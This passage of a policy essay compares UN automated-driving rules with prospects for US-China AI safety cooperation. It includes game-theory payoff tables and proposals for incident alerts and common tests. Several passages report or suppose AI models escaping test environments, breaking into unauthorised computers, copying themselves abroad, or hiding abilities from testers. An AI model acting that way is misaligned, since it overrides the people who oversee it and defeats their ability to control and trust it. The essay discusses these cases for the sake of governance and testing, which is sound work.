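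The binding rules are evidence for the view that China puts industrial growth and control of information first. Sheehan also partly holds this view. He and Singer wrote in October 2025 that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" in Framework 3.0. The July commentary on the *Qiushi* website called loss of control a real risk, but it also criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly and insisted that refusing AI was never the answer. When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

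Chinese companies don't behave as if they expect a halt either. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs also suspects that Chinese developers take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If officials share that view, they may worry about misbehaving agents and still see no reason to stop anyone from building the next model.

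Officials' concern about an AI catastrophe has grown since 2024, and party leaders probably take the risk seriously, since the party has printed warnings about it in its main theory journal. But the warnings about loss of control have not yet stopped anyone from doing anything, whereas content rules can stop a company from launching a chatbot. On present evidence, China is more cautious about robotaxis than about unreleased AI models.

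### What would separate the readings

The text of the AI law will be the first good test of whether concern about catastrophe has reached the people who write binding rules. If it has, the law should cover powerful models before release, and it might require developers to report models' escapes from test environments or let officials stop a training run. If control of information comes first, the law will probably regulate services the public uses and keep the exemption for research and internal use.

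A decision about an actual model would be stronger evidence than any law. Suppose the Cyberspace Administration refused to let Moonshot release the successor to K3 because the model had evaded its testers, even though it answered every political question correctly and no member of the public had complained. The refusal would cost a leading company money and delay a product the government wants, in order to prevent a harm that hadn't happened yet. None of the robotaxi cases involved a decision like this.

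If instead another flagship Chinese model breaks out of a test, and the company publishes its weights anyway while regulators take no visible action, then the warnings in *Qiushi* don't yet limit what Chinese laboratories may do. Regulators might still have acted in private, as they did with the permit freeze. But robotaxi companies couldn't hide the freeze for long, and outsiders would notice just as easily if a Chinese laboratory suddenly stopped releasing models.

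## International agreement on automated driving and its lessons for AI

On 24 June 2026, China and the United States voted for the same safety rules for driverless vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. The forum, usually called WP.29, is a United Nations body where governments write technical rules for vehicles with carmakers present. The European Union, Japan and Britain also backed the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

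The rules have two names, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185, because WP.29 voted on the same requirements under two treaties. China and the United States belong to only the weaker treaty.

### Ten years of drafting

Canada's delegate traced work on UN rules for automated driving back a decade, according to session reports on *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the working party on automated vehicles spent the past five years on the drafts. The working party approved them in January 2026, and NHTSA then asked the American public for comments.

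Experts were still editing the draft in May, often on very small points. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a report of one discussion in which an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others replied that the draft already listed animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter until July.

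China played a large part in writing the first global technical regulation on automated driving. Beijing Daily's *First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Approved* (2026) reports that since 2019 China has been a vice-chair of the working party and a co-chair of the smaller group that wrote the text. The industry ministry (MIIT) says China led the drafting of the core content, shared test data and submitted dozens of technical proposals. MIIT is praising itself, and Japan also had a co-chair, but a UN official called China's role "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

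### One text under two treaties

The older treaty dates from 1958, has 62 parties, and works through type approval by national authorities. Its current text (United Nations, 2016) requires every party that applies a regulation to accept the others' approvals under it "without requiring any further testing", which is called mutual recognition. If Germany approved a robotaxi model under Regulation 185, Japan could not insist on repeating the tests, though it could still decide where the taxis may carry passengers.

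The 1998 treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), does not provide for mutual recognition. Its parties write global regulations together and use them as a basis for their own rules. They adopt each regulation by consensus, so China or the United States could have blocked GTR 26. NHTSA explains that each country is then expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't do so notifies WP.29 in writing and gives the reason.

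| | 1958 treaty | 1998 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for automated driving | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
| Parties | Include the EU, Japan, Britain and Australia | Include China, the United States and Canada |
| Must a party accept another's approval? | Yes, if it applies the regulation | No |
| May a party keep stricter rules? | Yes, but a UN approval must suffice instead | Yes |
| What happens to a vehicle that breaks the rules? | Its approval may lapse, and other parties may ban it | National law decides |
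| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but each country has to write it into its own law |

Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. There are 62 parties, so 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would stop it. That is unlikely, since every party that voted in June supported it.

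Writing one text for both groups was hard because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, like the United States, let makers certify their own. The drafters mostly avoided the problem by regulating what a manufacturer must do and document, and leaving each country to decide who checks the documents and when. A European authority can review them before the first car is sold, while NHTSA could accept the maker's own certification and ask for the documents after a crash. China approves vehicle models in advance but is outside the 1958 treaty, so it can use the common text without having to accept other countries' approvals.

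### What the rules require and how China's standard builds on them

A manufacturer must have a safety management system, a documented way of finding and dealing with risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and show that its automated driving system "poses no unreasonable risk". Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report what goes wrong. The vehicles must also record safety data.

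GB 44721-2026, China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, has much the same structure. MIIT says it covers all the core technical content of GTR 26 and adds more detailed requirements for each level, more user training and a uniform set of test scenarios. The uniform scenarios matter most because they let a Chinese inspector put two companies' cars through the same test and compare them. Japan's co-chair told WP.29 that the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

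China issued its standard five weeks after the Geneva vote. The United States may take much longer, because a phrase like "no unreasonable risk" is probably too vague for a federal standard. NHTSA could avoid this problem by adopting the parts of GTR 26 that an outsider can measure. MEMA (2026), the American association of vehicle suppliers, points to a precedent, a US rule of December 2024 that adopted performance concepts from an earlier global regulation while keeping self-certification.

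The rules don't establish whether the technology is safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

### The joint proposal of November 2026

On 18 November seven parties (Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States) asked WP.29 to authorise a second phase of work. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the parties want at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. The request contains no new rules.

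It is not clear whether WP.29 approved it at that week's session, but the work is continuing. The parties to the 1998 treaty agreed in June to carry on, the working party extended the expert group's mandate by three years in September, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a meeting of the group in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

American and Chinese officials co-sponsored vehicle rules in Geneva in the same week that their governments were in dispute over semiconductors. The session ran from 17 to 20 November. On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China.

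### Why the two countries could agree, and on how little

Carmakers wanted common rules because they feared that a vehicle developed for one market would be shut out of others. Chinese companies have particularly good reason to want them. Under the 1958 treaty, recognition of a vehicle depends on which authority approved it, so a Chinese maker could seek approval in Europe and then sell in every country that applies Regulation 185.

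The countries also had a common vocabulary before they negotiated. Engineers in Detroit and Shanghai mean nearly the same thing by Level 4, and they test it in the same ways. Most of the negotiators were technical officials who met repeatedly for years, and national pride was not at stake in technical questions such as those about insects.

The most important reason for the agreement may be that neither government had to give anything up. A dangerous robotaxi mostly hurts people in the country that allowed it onto the road, so China and the United States would both want safe ones even if the other did nothing. They only needed to agree on how to describe and check safety.

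The agreement leaves out nearly everything China and the United States disagree on. It gives Chinese cars no access to the American market, where a federal rule bans Chinese driving software. It requires vehicles to record data, but Chinese law still governs whether a recording may leave China. GTR 26 provides for no inspectors or penalties. Some of the technical work is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics for later, although China's national standard already covers remote assistance and the Wuhan breakdown showed its importance.

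### Two versions of the AI race

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back their most powerful AI or race ahead with it. Each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In each cell below, the American score comes first.

In the version that the race argument assumes, the best outcome is to race while the other side holds back:

| | China holds back | China races |
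|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same scores, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

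Now suppose both governments believe that an AI built in a hurry might escape its maker's control. Winning the race alone is then worth less than holding back together, so those two scores change places:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back, but it still does better by racing if China races. Each side wants to match the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

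#### What evidence of Chinese caution changes

Let *p* be the probability that Americans assign to China holding back. In the second version, the average payoff to the United States is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, if it holds back, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so an American who raises the estimate from 40 to 60 percent should switch from racing to holding back.

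In the first version, the same news doesn't change the better choice for the United States, because racing beats holding back by exactly one point whatever *p* is. Proof that China would hold back would only assure the United States that it could win by racing.

So someone who cites Chinese caution as a reason for American restraint has to believe the second version, or something like it. Whether that version is right depends on how dangerous the most powerful AI is, which evidence about robotaxis can't settle.

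Even in the second version, the robotaxi record should change *p* only a little, since public anger seems to have driven the timing of the freezes and China's rules for unreleased AI models are much looser. If the record raised someone's estimate of *p* from 40 to 45 percent, racing would still have a slightly higher expected payoff, 2.45 compared with 2.35.

Verification matters more in the first version. Suppose the two countries sign an agreement with inspections, and a country caught racing alone loses 2 points because the other retaliates. If the chance of being caught is *q*, racing alone earns 4 − 2*q* points on average. Holding back with a partner earns 3, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, and neither side has to trust the other.

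### Objections to learning from cars

A better Baidu taxi doesn't threaten the United States, but China's state security minister has warned that American AI models could threaten Chinese infrastructure. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the two countries will agree to limit how capable their models are, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could agree about accidents. If a model escapes from a laboratory in Beijing and copies itself onto servers abroad, both governments have a problem, and neither gains if the other learns of it late.

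Models are also much harder to check than cars. A French official can buy a Chinese car and test it with a dummy pedestrian. A company can train a model in secret and copy it in minutes, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new system or answering customers' questions. Safety cases for cars also depend on the maker's honesty, but that offers little reassurance about AI, because crashes eventually expose a dishonest carmaker. Inspectors who looked for large data centres would at best find the biggest training runs. With present methods, an agreement therefore can't rely on outsiders detecting every dangerous model.

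A third objection is that caution at home doesn't make a country willing to be bound by international agreements. The permit freeze shows the problem, because the ministries announced neither its start nor its end. If the American government had slowed its own companies in response, it would have learned from a Chinese company's press release that China had resumed issuing permits.

The UN rules are better evidence of China's willingness to cooperate internationally than the freeze, because China helped write them and then put their core content into a mandatory standard. But it did so under a treaty that lets each party decline to adopt the rules. Neither China nor the United States has joined the treaty that would require them to accept foreign approvals.

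The process used for the car rules would also be too slow for AI. The rules took ten years, and the next amendments may not be ready until 2029, while AI developers replace their leading models several times a year. The guidance document that accompanies the rules could keep up. It creates no obligations, so experts can change it quickly. They adopted a version in September and had a revised one ready for the November session.

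### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In September 2026, China and the United States held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, they agreed to make the dialogue regular and set up a channel to notify each other of incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

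The United States and China don't yet use the same name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". The difference may be harmless, but car engineers agreed on what Level 4 meant before they tried to regulate it.

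On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest either government has come to the approach used for cars. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the phrase is weak evidence of a commitment. It is unclear whether the dialogue held the separate session planned for November.

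### Three steps that the car rules suggest

The incident channel is the easiest place to start because it already exists on paper. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The guidance document for the vehicle rules offers a way to fill this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it includes reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which events are critical.

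An AI version could require an alert whenever a model gets into a computer that its operators had not authorised it to use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July would have triggered an alert. It is less clear whether Kimi K3 would have done so when it got around a British test environment, so the wording would need to be debated, as the car experts debated insects.

Common tests would be harder. The two countries could agree on a method for checking whether a model tries to escape or hides its abilities from testers, and each could run the tests on its own companies' models without handing them over. Each would also learn what the other's regulators look for. They should probably leave out tests of hacking skill at first, because a good test of how well a model attacks power grids would also help someone build a model to do that. Common tests would make it easier to believe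 a government that said it was holding back, though they wouldn't prove it.

Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's evaluation of a model without repeating it, is the furthest off. China and the United States don't accept each other's approvals even for cars. Mutual recognition could begin, as the 1958 treaty did, among countries that trust one another's testers, with Britain's AI Security Institute among the first to take part. Under that treaty, if a product doesn't match its approval, other members may ban it until the maker fixes the fault. If the fault remains after three months, the country that approved the product must normally withdraw the approval.

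The same remedy would work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but would do little for one with open weights, such as Kimi K3.
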